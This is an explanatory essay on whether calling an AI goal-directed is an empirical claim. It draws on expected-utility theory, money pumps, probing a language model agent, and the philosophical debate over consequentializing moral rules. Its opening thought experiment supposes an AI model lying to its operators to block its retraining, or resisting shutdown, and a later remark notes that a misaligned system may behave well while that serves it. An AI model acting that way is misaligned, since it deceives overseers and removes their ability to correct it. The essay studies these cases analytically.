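# Is calling an AI goal-directed an empirical claim or a choice of how to describe outcomes?

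## The question and the ideas it rests on

In AI research, a system counts as goal-directed if it acts to bring about certain states of the world and keeps doing so when its circumstances change. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes this as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A related idea in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, is that an agent with suitably orderly preferences acts as if it were maximising a quantity called expected utility. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether someone who applies either description to a machine is making a claim that evidence could refute or just choosing a way to describe whatever the machine does.

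Suppose an AI assistant never lies. One engineer says it follows a rule, "do not lie". A colleague says it pursues a goal, to maximise the number of moments at which it has not lied. Both descriptions fit the logs, in which every answer is truthful. Could any further observation settle the engineers' disagreement?

At first it looks as if several could. Suppose the operators plan to retrain the assistant so that it lies to customers every day, and that one lie to the operators now would stop them. An assistant that follows the rule tells the truth, and the retraining goes ahead. An assistant that maximises lie-free moments tells the lie. Or suppose the operators want to shut the assistant down. If the tally covers only moments when the assistant is running, shutdown ends the tally, and the assistant has a reason to resist. If later moments count too, that reason disappears, because a machine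 that is off tells no lies. So the colleague has made no prediction about shutdown until the colleague decides what goes into the tally. And there is always another move. If the assistant refuses to tell the one useful lie, the colleague can score each option by a single feature, whether the act now on offer is a lie, and ignore everything that follows from it. The assistant is then "maximising" again, and the new description agrees with the rule in every possible case. (Moral philosophers, who do the same with ethical theories, call it consequentializing.)

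The question matters for AI risk because an AI that has a goal for how the world should be can use resources and its own survival to achieve it, almost whatever the goal is, while an AI that only avoids lying may have no use for either. Grace reconstructs an argument that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed because incoherent preferences put whoever has them at a disadvantage. But if every system is goal-directed under some description, that conclusion gives no reason to worry about any of them.

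### Outcomes and expected utility

An outcome is whatever the person describing a choice takes the choice to bring about. The dispute is over how much an outcome includes. The engineer's colleague first included moments, then included only the present act. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. When an agent cannot be sure which outcome will follow, the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

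Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online introduction to the subject, uses a small gamble to show how to calculate expected utility. Someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. They can trade one apple for a coin toss that gives them one orange on heads and three plums on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. This is more than the 1 they get from keeping the apple, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the toss.

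A ranking of outcomes alone does not determine their utilities precisely enough to compare gambles by average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two fifty-fifty gambles, one over prizes with utilities 2 and 4, the other over prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble is better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the four prizes in the same order but increases the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble better.

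The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by asking which gambles a person prefers. Suppose you would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Bangkok, and in Bangkok than in Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then find the lottery between those two cities that you like exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and every choice between lotteries would stay the same.

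### The four axioms and the money pump

The holiday method assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on preferences. They define a lottery as any assignment of probabilities to a finite set of outcomes, which may themselves be lotteries.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it for a modest gain. People often object that they would never stake their life for $10, and the standard reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia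 of Philosophy, is that they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries make no difference to how the agent ranks them. If you like an orange at least as much as an apple, you must like a coin toss for an orange or a plum at least as much as a coin toss for an apple or a plum.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

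$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $O_k$. The function is unique apart from its zero and its unit: any other that does the job has the form $a \cdot u + b$, with $a$ positive. Results of this kind go by the name of representation theorems, because they turn a pattern of preferences into a formula that represents it.

The formula is derived from the agent's preferences. These can cover any finite list of outcomes, whether fruits, bank balances or entire biographies, and the agent may rank them in any consistent order. The theorem doesn't define what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition mean only a disposition to choose. Completeness then holds automatically, because an agent who must choose will end up with one option or the other. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,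 mean a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may lack a judgement about some pairs of outcomes.

One well-known argument for satisfying the axioms is that an agent that violates them can lose money for nothing. For example, an agent might prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, each time strongly enough to pay a cent for the fruit it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a trader one cent to swap the apple for a cherry, a second cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the trades, and a hundred rounds cost the agent $3. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to the apple than to the banana, to the banana than to the cherry, and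 to the cherry than to the apple.

This is a money pump, and the example is an argument only against cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. Defending the other axioms requires different money pumps. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling ones for completeness, transitivity and a version of independence, but not for continuity.

The pump also works only if the agent cares about its cents, or about something they stand for, such as time, and if the apple at the end is the same outcome as the apple at the beginning. An agent that prefers "an apple after a round of trading" to "an apple and no trading" has spent three cents to get an outcome it prefers.

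### Snapshots, histories and policies

That last agent cares about how things went as well as how they ended. A snapshot is the state of the world at one time. A history is the whole sequence of states, observations and actions up to some point. Suppose two working days end in the same snapshot, with the report filed and the customer satisfied, but the assistant lied on only one of them and the lie left no trace. A utility function over final snapshots must give both days the same number, while one over histories can give them different numbers.

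A utility function over sequences can distinguish many more outcomes than one over final states. Suppose a machine sets a lamp to on or off once a minute for ten minutes. The lamp has two possible final states, and there are 1,024 possible sequences of settings. A preference for the lamp to be on at the end explains at most the tenth setting. A utility function over sequences can assign 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other 1,023, and so "explain" all ten settings, whatever they were.

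A policy specifies what an agent would do after every possible history. Observers rarely see more than a small part of one. If the same machine receives a red or green signal before each setting, then over ten minutes it could have to respond to any of 2,046 different strings of signals, from a single red to ten greens in a row. One run shows its response to only ten of these strings.

### Three readings of "the AI is goal-directed"

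The sentence "the AI is goal-directed" has at least three meanings. It may mean that the acts people have observed fit some utility function. It may mean that a single utility function fits what the system would do across many circumstances, most of which never arise. Or it may mean that something inside the system represents a goal and produces the system's acts. Whether the sentence is an empirical claim or a choice of description may depend on which meaning is intended.

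Calling an AI goal-directed is a choice of description if the claim is only about the record of what the AI did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. No log of the AI's behavior can therefore be evidence against the claim.

Claims about dispositions look more empirical. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), by Rajcic, an AI researcher, and Søgaard, a philosopher and computer scientist, discusses a definition of this kind from MacDermott and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts its decisions. The paper's running example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. A mouse that wanders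 at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the uniquely best turn scores highest. An experimenter can move the cheese and watch what the mouse does, but has to specify beforehand which utility functions count. If any function over histories is allowed, the experimenter can tailor one to a whole policy as easily as to a single run, and the claim is empty again.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a deeper problem, which is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may aim to win or to win by a margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. The examples seem to support the weaker claim that a finite series of tests may never separate all the candidate goals. If the cheese is swapped for another piece, or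 the mouse is fed first, some candidates will predict its behaviour badly while others still predict it well. A person picks the candidates, but how well each one predicts depends on what the mouse does, so evidence can still settle a good deal.

Even a perfect fit to behaviour does not show what produces it. Arbital gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, rejects every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between. These choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit one of $590,000. Robert may have no price in mind, and may just keep reallocating the budget until no change would save more lives. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, draws a similar distinction about the probabilities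 in representation theorems. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that the probabilities merely summarise a pattern in them, while realists hold that the probabilities stand for something psychologically real that helps to cause the preferences. One can ask the same question about utilities.

Researchers can look inside an AI system, which they can't do with Robert. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, steer towards a goal square on a grid with walls. They found no significant change in its performance when they rotated and mirrored the grids, which is evidence about its dispositions. They then trained probes, which are small models used to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map with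 the agent's approximate position and the location of the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The moves alone could not have shown that the network carried this information. Whether the map causes the moves is a further question, since a network may carry information that it does not use.

A system's dispositions may not match the goal, if any, represented in its mechanism. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system may fail at a task because it lacks skill, not because it lacks a goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well as long as that is useful to it. Conversely, an enormous table listing one move for every position could make all the same choices as a goal-seeker, though nothing in the table represents the goal.

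The engineer and the colleague have nothing to argue about in the logs of the assistant that never lies. They do disagree about its dispositions, provided the colleague says in advance what the tally includes, and they can test this by giving the assistant a chance to tell one lie that would prevent many. If they can read its internal states, they can also look for something that counts lie-free moments, or for something that only checks the next sentence against what the assistant takes to be true.

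## Rewriting moral rules as rankings of outcomes

The colleague who turned "do not lie" into a score for each option was using a technique that came out of a long dispute in moral philosophy between consequentialists and deontologists.

Consequentialists hold that an act is permissible if no available alternative has a better outcome, and wrong otherwise. They disagree about what makes an outcome better. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, the best-known version, ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain, while an egoist ranks them by how good they are for the person acting.

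Deontologists hold that the better outcome does not always decide what a person may do. Lazar gives examples in *Duty and Doubt*. If you have the last ticket to a play and someone else would enjoy it a bit more, giving it to them leads to the better outcome, but you may keep it. If you could save five people by killing one innocent person for their organs, the outcome with five survivors looks better, but you must not kill that person. Philosophers call the freedom to keep the ticket an option and the ban on killing for organs a constraint.

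Philippa Foot, a critic of consequentialism, traced its appeal to the thought that nobody could be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Many philosophers who find that thought appealing cannot accept the verdict about the organs. Consequentializers try to avoid the verdict while keeping the rule "do what has the top-ranked outcome". They change the ranking until the rule's verdicts match the deontologist's.

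### Counting the act as part of its outcome

Utilitarians usually take the outcome of an act to be what the act causes. If breaking a promise would cause as much happiness as keeping it, the two outcomes tie and either act is permissible. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that philosophers now usually define an act's outcome as everything that would be true if the person performed the act, including the fact that they performed it. An outcome in which someone breaks a promise can then rank below one that is otherwise identical.

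In 1993, James Dreier turned this into a general method, which treats whatever features of acts are morally relevant in a theory as features of outcomes. Peterson (2008) applies it to the Kantian claim that lying is always wrong by giving truth-telling a high utility and lying a low one. The method also works on theories that make no reference to outcomes. Some religious thinkers hold that an act is right because it accords with God's will, and that God wills obedience to the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can rank every outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above every outcome in which the agent breaks one. The same murders and lies are then wrong on both views, but for different reasons. Whether the two views are then separate theories is disputed.

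The recipe leaves open how much a broken promise counts. If a large enough benefit can excuse a broken promise under the original theory, the consequentialist gives broken promises a moderate penalty. If nothing can excuse one, the consequentialist compares outcomes by their broken promises first and considers everything else only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by the first letter and use the second only when the first letters match.

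### Abe's promise

Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. The three promises are equally important. Most people think Abe should keep his.

A ranking that treats broken promises as bad, no matter who breaks them, gives the opposite result. Two broken promises are worse than one, so the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise ranks higher. A heavier penalty for each broken promise only widens the gap. Giving promise-keeping lexical priority doesn't help either, because two broken promises would still rank below one.

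A shared ranking that penalises Abe's broken promises more than other people's would give the right answer for Abe, but it would require Bert to break a promise whenever doing so stopped Abe from breaking one. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that every shared ranking has a similar problem. Suppose that in one world I violate someone's rights and you violate nobody's, and in a second world you are the violator and I am not. If neither of us may violate rights, even to prevent a violation by the other, then I must choose the second world and you must choose the first. Any ranking we share places one of the worlds at least as high as the other, so it permits one of us to violate someone's rights.

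In 1983, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen discussed a solution, which is to let the ranking depend on who is doing it. With an evaluator-relative ranking, Abe can rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise highest while a bystander ranks it lowest. Suppose, for example, that each person subtracts 10 points for every promise they break themselves and 1 point for every promise someone else breaks.

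| Outcome | Abe's score | Bert's score | A bystander's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise; Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −11 | −2 |
| Abe breaks his promise; Bert and Carl keep theirs | −10 | −1 | −1 |

Abe maximises his own score by keeping his promise. Bert and the bystander would prefer him to break it, but they do not make the choice.

Sen's approach has a rationale beyond giving the right verdict. Abe has a responsibility for his own promises that he does not have for Bert's or Carl's. Dreier also points out that parents may fittingly care more about their own children's safety than about that of other people's children, and nobody thinks they are mistaken about which outcome is better overall.

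If Abe's own broken promises have a weight of 10, he should break a promise when this would stop eleven other people from breaking theirs. A deontologist who thinks that no number of other people's broken promises could justify this has to give Abe's own promises lexical priority. Even then, if Abe could prevent himself from breaking two promises tomorrow by breaking one today, breaking it would come out better in his private ranking. To rule that out, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person, with a special penalty for a promise that Abe breaks now.

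### A recipe that reproduces the verdicts

Adjusting weights case by case is laborious, but philosophers have a shortcut called the Footian procedure, after Foot. For any moral theory and any situation in which someone must choose, the procedure ranks the outcome of every available act the theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids.

Suppose a moral theory permits acts A and B and forbids C. The procedure ranks the outcomes of A and B as tied for first, with the outcome of C below them. A consequentialist using this ranking permits A and B, because no outcome ranks higher than theirs, and forbids C, because its outcome ranks lower. These verdicts must match the theory's because the ranking was built from the theory's verdicts. For the same reason, the ranking cannot help anyone who does not already know what the theory permits.

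Many people think that some permissible acts are morally better than others, as when someone goes beyond the call of duty. A single ranking of outcomes can't record both that A and B are permissible and that A is better. If A's outcome ranks higher, the consequentialist rule makes B wrong, and if the outcomes tie, the ranking omits that A is better.

Consequentializers usually deal with this by using two rankings. The philosopher Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism ranks outcomes by how good they are for everyone, and separately by how good they are for everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin is better overall, and giving it away is better for others. Neither act ranks higher on both, so you may do either.

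Sider's theory lets people sacrifice their own interests but not favour them. Suppose you and two strangers are in equal pain, and you have two painkiller tablets. You have built up a tolerance and would need both, while each stranger needs only one. Giving the tablets away is better overall and better for others, so Sider's theory requires it. Many people think that you may keep them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory from Douglas Portmore, a defender of consequentializing, that permits this by giving the agent's own welfare ten times its usual weight in the overall ranking. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 on that ranking and 0 for others, while giving them away scores 2 on both. Each act scores higher than the other on one ranking, so both are permissible. Throwing the tablets away scores 0 on both and is wrong.

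The encyclopedia points out that the number ten is arbitrary, but the choice affects which acts are wrong. If you could relieve eleven strangers instead of two, giving away the tablets would score 11 on both rankings, and keeping them would be wrong.

### Brown's three conditions

The Footian procedure produces a separate little ranking for each person in each situation. Brown asks when all these rankings fit together into one. He takes the outcome of an act to be an entire possible world, with its whole history. A moral theory then amounts to a function $R$, where $R_i(A)$ is the set of worlds that person $i$ may choose from the set $A$. Brown calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, in every situation, the permissible choices are the top-ranked ones. He proves that this holds if and only if the theory meets three conditions:

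- Agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$. Two people with the same alternatives may choose the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A)$ is never empty. Something is always permissible.
- Dominance: if $x$ is permissible and $y$ is wrong in one situation, $y$ is wrong in every other situation in which that person could choose $x$.

The proof builds the ranking from choices between pairs of worlds. World $y$ is at least as good as world $x$ if a person choosing only between the two is permitted to choose $y$. The ban on dilemmas ensures that the ranking covers every pair, dominance makes it transitive, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

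Brown argues that consequentialism could be false even though he defines "the good" as whatever ought to be maximised. This definition may seem to make the theory trivial, because it reduces consequentialism to the statement that what ought to be maximised ought to be maximised. Brown compares this to "phlogiston", the word eighteenth-century chemists introduced for the substance that burning releases. "The substance that burning releases is released by burning" sounds trivially true, but it is false because there is no such substance. Likewise, there may be no one thing that everybody ought to maximise.

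Constraints violate agent neutrality, as the example of the two violators shows. Sen's device avoids this problem, and Brown considers a formal version that ranks pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds. But I never have to choose between a world as ranked for me and a world as ranked for you, so we could reorder those pairs without changing any verdict. More than one ranking therefore fits the theory. Brown concludes that, under such theories, each person has something different to maximise.

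That seems right, but it is a weak objection to someone who wanted only to reproduce the verdicts, since a separate ranking for each person does that. Others dispute the link between constraints and agent-relativity. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that some versions of deontology are agent-neutral. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* defends a consequentialism that is neutral between agents but assesses outcomes from a first-person perspective. On this view, everyone can agree that "I break my promise" is a bad thing to bring about.

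Dominance rules out theories that require an act only to be good enough. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much welfare as the best alternative. If the alternatives produce 120, 100 and 80 units of welfare, the cutoff is 96 and the act that produces 80 is wrong. If 60 replaces the 120, the cutoff falls to 80 and that act becomes permissible. The act that produces 100 is permissible in both cases, so no fixed ranking can give both verdicts, because it would have to put 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second. Theories with two rankings fail in the same way. Brown shows this for Sider's theory and says that it also holds for Portmore's. The consequentializer can let the ranking change with the set of alternatives, but Brown objects, as he did to Sen's device, that the theory then no longer selects one ranking.

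Brown thinks these exclusions are good news for consequentialism because they show that it has content. It loses that content if the ranking may change with the person and with the set of alternatives, because the ranking can then reproduce any verdicts, so long as at least one act is permissible in every situation.

### When every act is wrong

Moral dilemmas are the remaining case. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen describes a man named David who promises to call his wife at exactly five o'clock, forgets, and then promises to call a friend at the same time. If breaking a promise is always wrong, everything David can do is wrong, so the Footian procedure has no permissible act to put on top. But in any complete and transitive ranking, at least one of David's acts will have nothing above it, and the consequentialist will permit that act.

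Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible, so a consequentializer who wants to cover only plausible theories can ignore it. He also considers leaving some outcomes unranked and requiring an act to be at least as good as every alternative. If the two phone calls were unranked against each other, neither would meet this requirement. But Dreier doubts that this makes sense, because it is hard to see why David ought to do neither act just because they are unranked. Brown has a similar objection. Suppose someone promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. Even if it is neither more impressive than Stonehenge, nor less, nor equally impressive, they have kept the promise, because you cannot name a more impressive sight. In the same way, if no alternative is better than an act, that act is one of the best, and a consequentialist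 has to permit it.

Martin Peterson replies that the ranking can be circular. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, then each act has another ranked above it, so all three are wrong. This gives the right verdicts, but it abandons transitivity, which Brown regards as part of what it means to rank outcomes. It also rules out utilities, because no assignment of numbers fits a circular ranking, as with the apple, the banana and the cherry.

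Suikkanen finds five ways of building dilemmas into consequentialism and argues that all of them produce dilemmas in the wrong cases unless they rely on assumptions with no independent support. For example, suppose we say that the value of keeping promises and the value of avoiding harm are incomparable, and that it is wrong to choose either of two incomparable options. If you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon tells you that your friend will suffer twenty years of agony if you go, this view implies that you face a dilemma. But obviously you should stay at home. We could say that the two values are incomparable only in the cases that strike us as dilemmas. Suikkanen accepts that this reproduces the verdicts, but objects that it cannot help us find out which cases are dilemmas, because we have to assume that at the start.

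### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

The argument so far applies to people who know what their acts will lead to. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is not enough, and the consequentializer needs utilities that can be averaged. Such utilities cannot represent some prohibitions, even if each person has a separate utility function.

Lazar notes that many of us drive to the shops for trivial reasons, such as wanting chocolate, and knowingly impose a small risk of death on the people we pass. Someone who accepts an absolute prohibition on killing might refuse to take any such risk. Let $N$ be the outcome in which this person gets the chocolate and nobody dies, $H$ the outcome in which they stay at home without it, and $D$ the outcome in which they kill a pedestrian on the way. They rank $N$ above $H$ and $H$ above $D$. Continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, then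 requires that they find some lottery between $N$ and $D$ exactly as good as $H$. But they consider any lottery with a nonzero probability of $D$ worse than $H$, and a lottery with zero probability of $D$ is just $N$, which they consider better than $H$. Their preferences therefore violate continuity, and no ordinary utility function represents them.

We can check this without the theorem. Let $p$ be the probability of killing someone. To prefer staying at home, an expected-utility maximiser needs

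$$(1-p)\,u(N) + p\,u(D) < u(H), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{u(N)-u(H)}{u(N)-u(D)}.$$

The fraction on the right is a fixed positive number, so some probabilities are smaller than it. If the chocolate is worth 1, staying at home 0 and the death minus one billion, the maximiser drives whenever the chance of killing someone is below about one in a billion. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but it stays above zero.

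Making the penalty infinite causes a problem when every option carries some risk. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure the disease, but they could cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. The doctor should obviously give the third drug. But if death has an infinite penalty, each drug has an expected utility of minus infinity, so all three rank as equally good.

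The doctor can do better by giving each option two numbers, one for the risk of death and one for everything else, and comparing the second only when the first numbers tie. This picks the right drug. It also represents the person who will not drive, because no amount of chocolate makes up for even a slightly higher chance of killing somebody. Smith wants to avoid such extreme caution by letting people ignore negligible risks. Lazar sees a problem with ignoring every possibility below some probability, because we could divide "a pedestrian steps into the road" into thousands of more specific possibilities, according to the pedestrian's speed and position, until each was improbable enough to ignore. Smith proposes to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the event would be rather than how improbable it is.

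An ordinary utility function can represent a less demanding prohibition. Suppose someone thinks a death is worse than any number of mild headaches, but does not refuse every risk of death. Smith describes a solution that he credits to Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), which uses orthodox expected utility theory to defend moral absolutism. Each extra headache adds less disutility than the one before, so one headache scores −1, two score −1.5, three score −1.75, and no number of them ever reaches −2. A death can then score −2 or lower. If it scores −2 million, preventing any number of headaches would not justify a one-in-a-million risk of death, but preventing a single headache would justify a risk of one in three million. Smith objects that this values one person's headache less than another's just because other people have headaches too.

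So an observer could not tell whether someone had a utility function just from learning that the person would never choose a certain death over headaches. The observer would also have to see how the person responded to small risks of death.

Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, argues against accepting continuity in easy cases but rejecting it when the stakes are grave. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, someone who maximises a smoothly varying quantity, such as lifetime income, and accepts continuity in easy cases must also accept it for catastrophes. A person with an absolute prohibition on killing could answer that killing does not lie on any such smooth scale.

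### Lazar's decision theory for deontologists

Lazar, himself a deontologist, thinks that deontologists should instead handle small risks by calculating expected utilities in the usual way, but with utilities that measure how strongly moral reasons support an act. A killing then weighs heavily, but an improbable killing weighs less. This requires moral reasons to be comparable, and Lazar argues that they must be. If killing an innocent person and destroying a beautiful landscape were incomparable, even a tiny chance of either could leave us with no way to choose, and nearly every decision carries some such chance.

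He does not justify this method with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because he expects deontologists to violate its axioms. He borrows an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You may play golf instead of taking a great risk to save a drowning child, and you may save the child instead of keeping an appointment, but you may not play golf instead of keeping the appointment. The relation "may do this instead of that" is therefore not transitive. Strictly, the example is about permissions, but consequentializers derive the preferences they attribute to an agent from permissions.

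Constraints fit into Lazar's theory easily. Abe has an especially strong reason to keep his own promise, and that reason is weighed in the calculation like any other. Options are harder to fit in, because a rule that always selects the act with the highest expected value doesn't permit anything less. Lazar therefore changes the rule to one he calls COST. Under COST, you may always do the act with the highest expected value. You may also do something else if every better act would either impose an unreasonable extra cost on you or be better only because it benefits you.

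In the theatre ticket example, suppose the play is worth 8 to you and 10 to the other person. Giving the ticket away is better by 2, but you lose 8. If that is an unreasonable loss for so small a gain, you may keep the ticket. Now suppose the other person has only a 50% chance of being able to come. The expected value of giving the ticket away falls to 5. Keeping it is now better, but only because of what you gain, so you may still give it away.

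The method has trouble with the view that no number of headaches outweighs a life. Suppose a doctor can treat either one patient who may die or a crowd of people who may get headaches. If the patient would certainly die without treatment, the headaches count for nothing. But if the patient would survive anyway, the headaches count, and with enough people they can outweigh the chance of a death. Lazar suggests that deontologists can adopt a more complicated theory of how reasons combine, or accept the trade-off.

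He agrees with the consequentializers that every moral theory probably yields a ranking of outcomes, but he denies that everyone with a plausible moral theory can be represented as maximising something once their choices involve risk.

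## Whether theories with the same verdicts say the same thing

Suppose a ranking of outcomes reproduces every verdict of some deontological theory. One person thinks a lie is wrong because it disrespects the listener, and another thinks it is wrong because outcomes in which one lies rank below outcomes in which one does not. They condemn the same lies in every possible case. Do they disagree about anything?

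Consequentializers answer this differently, depending on why they want to rewrite theories in the first place.

### Three reasons to consequentialize

Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* separates three arguments that other philosophers had tended to conflate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their proponents earnest, notational and pragmatic consequentializers.

Earnest consequentializers, such as Portmore, want a better moral theory that keeps the appealing idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome, but avoids utilitarianism's counterintuitive verdicts. This works only if the idea is as attractive as they think, the rewritten theory preserves it, and the rewriting loses nothing equally attractive.

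Earnest consequentializers start with separate judgements about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, then adjust those judgements and the verdicts until the two fit. They do not need to match every verdict, so they do not use the Footian procedure, which builds the ranking of outcomes from the verdicts. Suppose a theory implies that I should turn my daughter in to the police, but it seems that I ought to prefer the outcome in which I don't. An earnest consequentializer has to give up one of these judgements, possibly the verdict.

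Notational consequentializers, such as Dreier, want to show that the choice between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is unimportant. To do this, they need a consequentialist counterpart for every plausible theory and an argument that the theory and its counterpart are really the same theory.

Pragmatic consequentializers want a convenient representation. Lazar, who wants to extend his deontological theory to uncertain outcomes, calls his interest "purely instrumental". He needs the ranking of outcomes to match his theory's verdicts, but he can accept that it does not explain them.

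Schroeder points out that the earnest and notational arguments are incompatible. If "the best outcome" just means "the outcome most worth choosing", it is true by definition that we may choose the best outcome, so this can't be a reason to prefer consequentialism. A rewritten theory also can't be more attractive than the original if they are the same theory.

The pragmatic argument is compatible with either of the others, but a convenient notation can still mislead its users. Colyvan, Cox and Steele, who model deontology this way, ask how a deontologist would rank an act with an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation or being morally neutral. Schroeder replies that for some Kantians there is no such act, because they think our obligations are to act on certain principles, and a person either acts on a principle or does not, whatever happens afterwards.

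His other example comes from health economics. Most people care about how health is distributed as well as how much of it there is. Economists can include this concern in a cost-effectiveness calculation, but the simplest calculation just adds up the benefits. When Christopher Murray discussed how to construct the disability-adjusted life year, a measure of population health, he cited much evidence that people care about distribution. He left distribution out of the measure because the evidence was conflicting and the basis for such concerns was contentious. The mathematics didn't require this choice, but the simple sum was the default, and departing from it needed a consensus.

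### Dreier's argument from Celsius and Fahrenheit

The notational argument bears most directly on whether "it pursues a goal" is just a way of describing an agent. It has two premises:

1. Every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case.
2. Theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation.

If both are true, we can write any plausible theory in either form, and the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty.

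Brown's results challenge premise 1, and Dreier replies that the theories that can't be rewritten are implausible. We can accept that reply, but premise 2 is harder to defend. Dreier compares the two theories to two reports of the temperature of a pot of water. If one person says it is 100 degrees Celsius and another says it is 212 degrees Fahrenheit, nobody thinks they disagree.

His moral example, which Schroeder quotes, is about equality. John Rawls held that equality does not make an outcome good but helps make it right to produce that outcome. Suppose a consequentialist replies that equality helps make the act right by making the outcome good. If both give equality the same weight in every decision, they seem to disagree only about whether to use the word "good".

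Dreier can extend this to every theory only if "good" has no meaning of its own that could differ from "worth choosing". He takes this thought from Foot, who doubted that we have any idea of a good state of affairs before we adopt a moral theory. Dreier describes his view as a suspicion.

The comparison with temperature assumes what he needs to prove. Celsius and Fahrenheit are two notations because both scales measure one physical quantity, and we can convert any reading with the formula F = 1.8C + 32. But deontologists deny that there is one quantity behind all our moral verdicts.

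Schroeder illustrates this with a view Robert Nozick described, on which we should maximise the total happiness of all living beings, but within strict limits on what we may do to humans: we may never sacrifice them for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and we can trade one being's happiness against another's, while the limits only sort acts into permitted and forbidden. So someone who holds this view has a good reason to call happiness "goodness" and the limits something else.

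We could still combine both parts into one ranking by placing every act that respects the limits above every act that violates them, but this loses information. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. Many deontologists would consider this wrong even though its outcome is better than that of the permitted alternatives. The combined ranking places it, at best, just below the least good permissible act, close to the act of someone who gives slightly too little to charity. The ranking correctly classes both acts as wrong, but it no longer shows that the doctor's act did more good than the alternatives.

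The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to doubt that "has the top-ranked outcome" means the same as "ought to be done". In an example from Frank Jackson, wonderful things will happen if I raise both arms, dreadful things will happen if I raise only the left, and things will be OK otherwise. I am free to raise both, but I know that if I raise the left I will not raise the right. Some philosophers say I should not raise my left arm, because something dreadful would follow. Others say I should, because raising both arms is the best thing I can do and requires raising the left. Both sides rank the outcomes in the same order but disagree about what I ought to do, so the step from a ranking to an "ought" is a substantive claim that people can dispute.

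### What makes the act wrong

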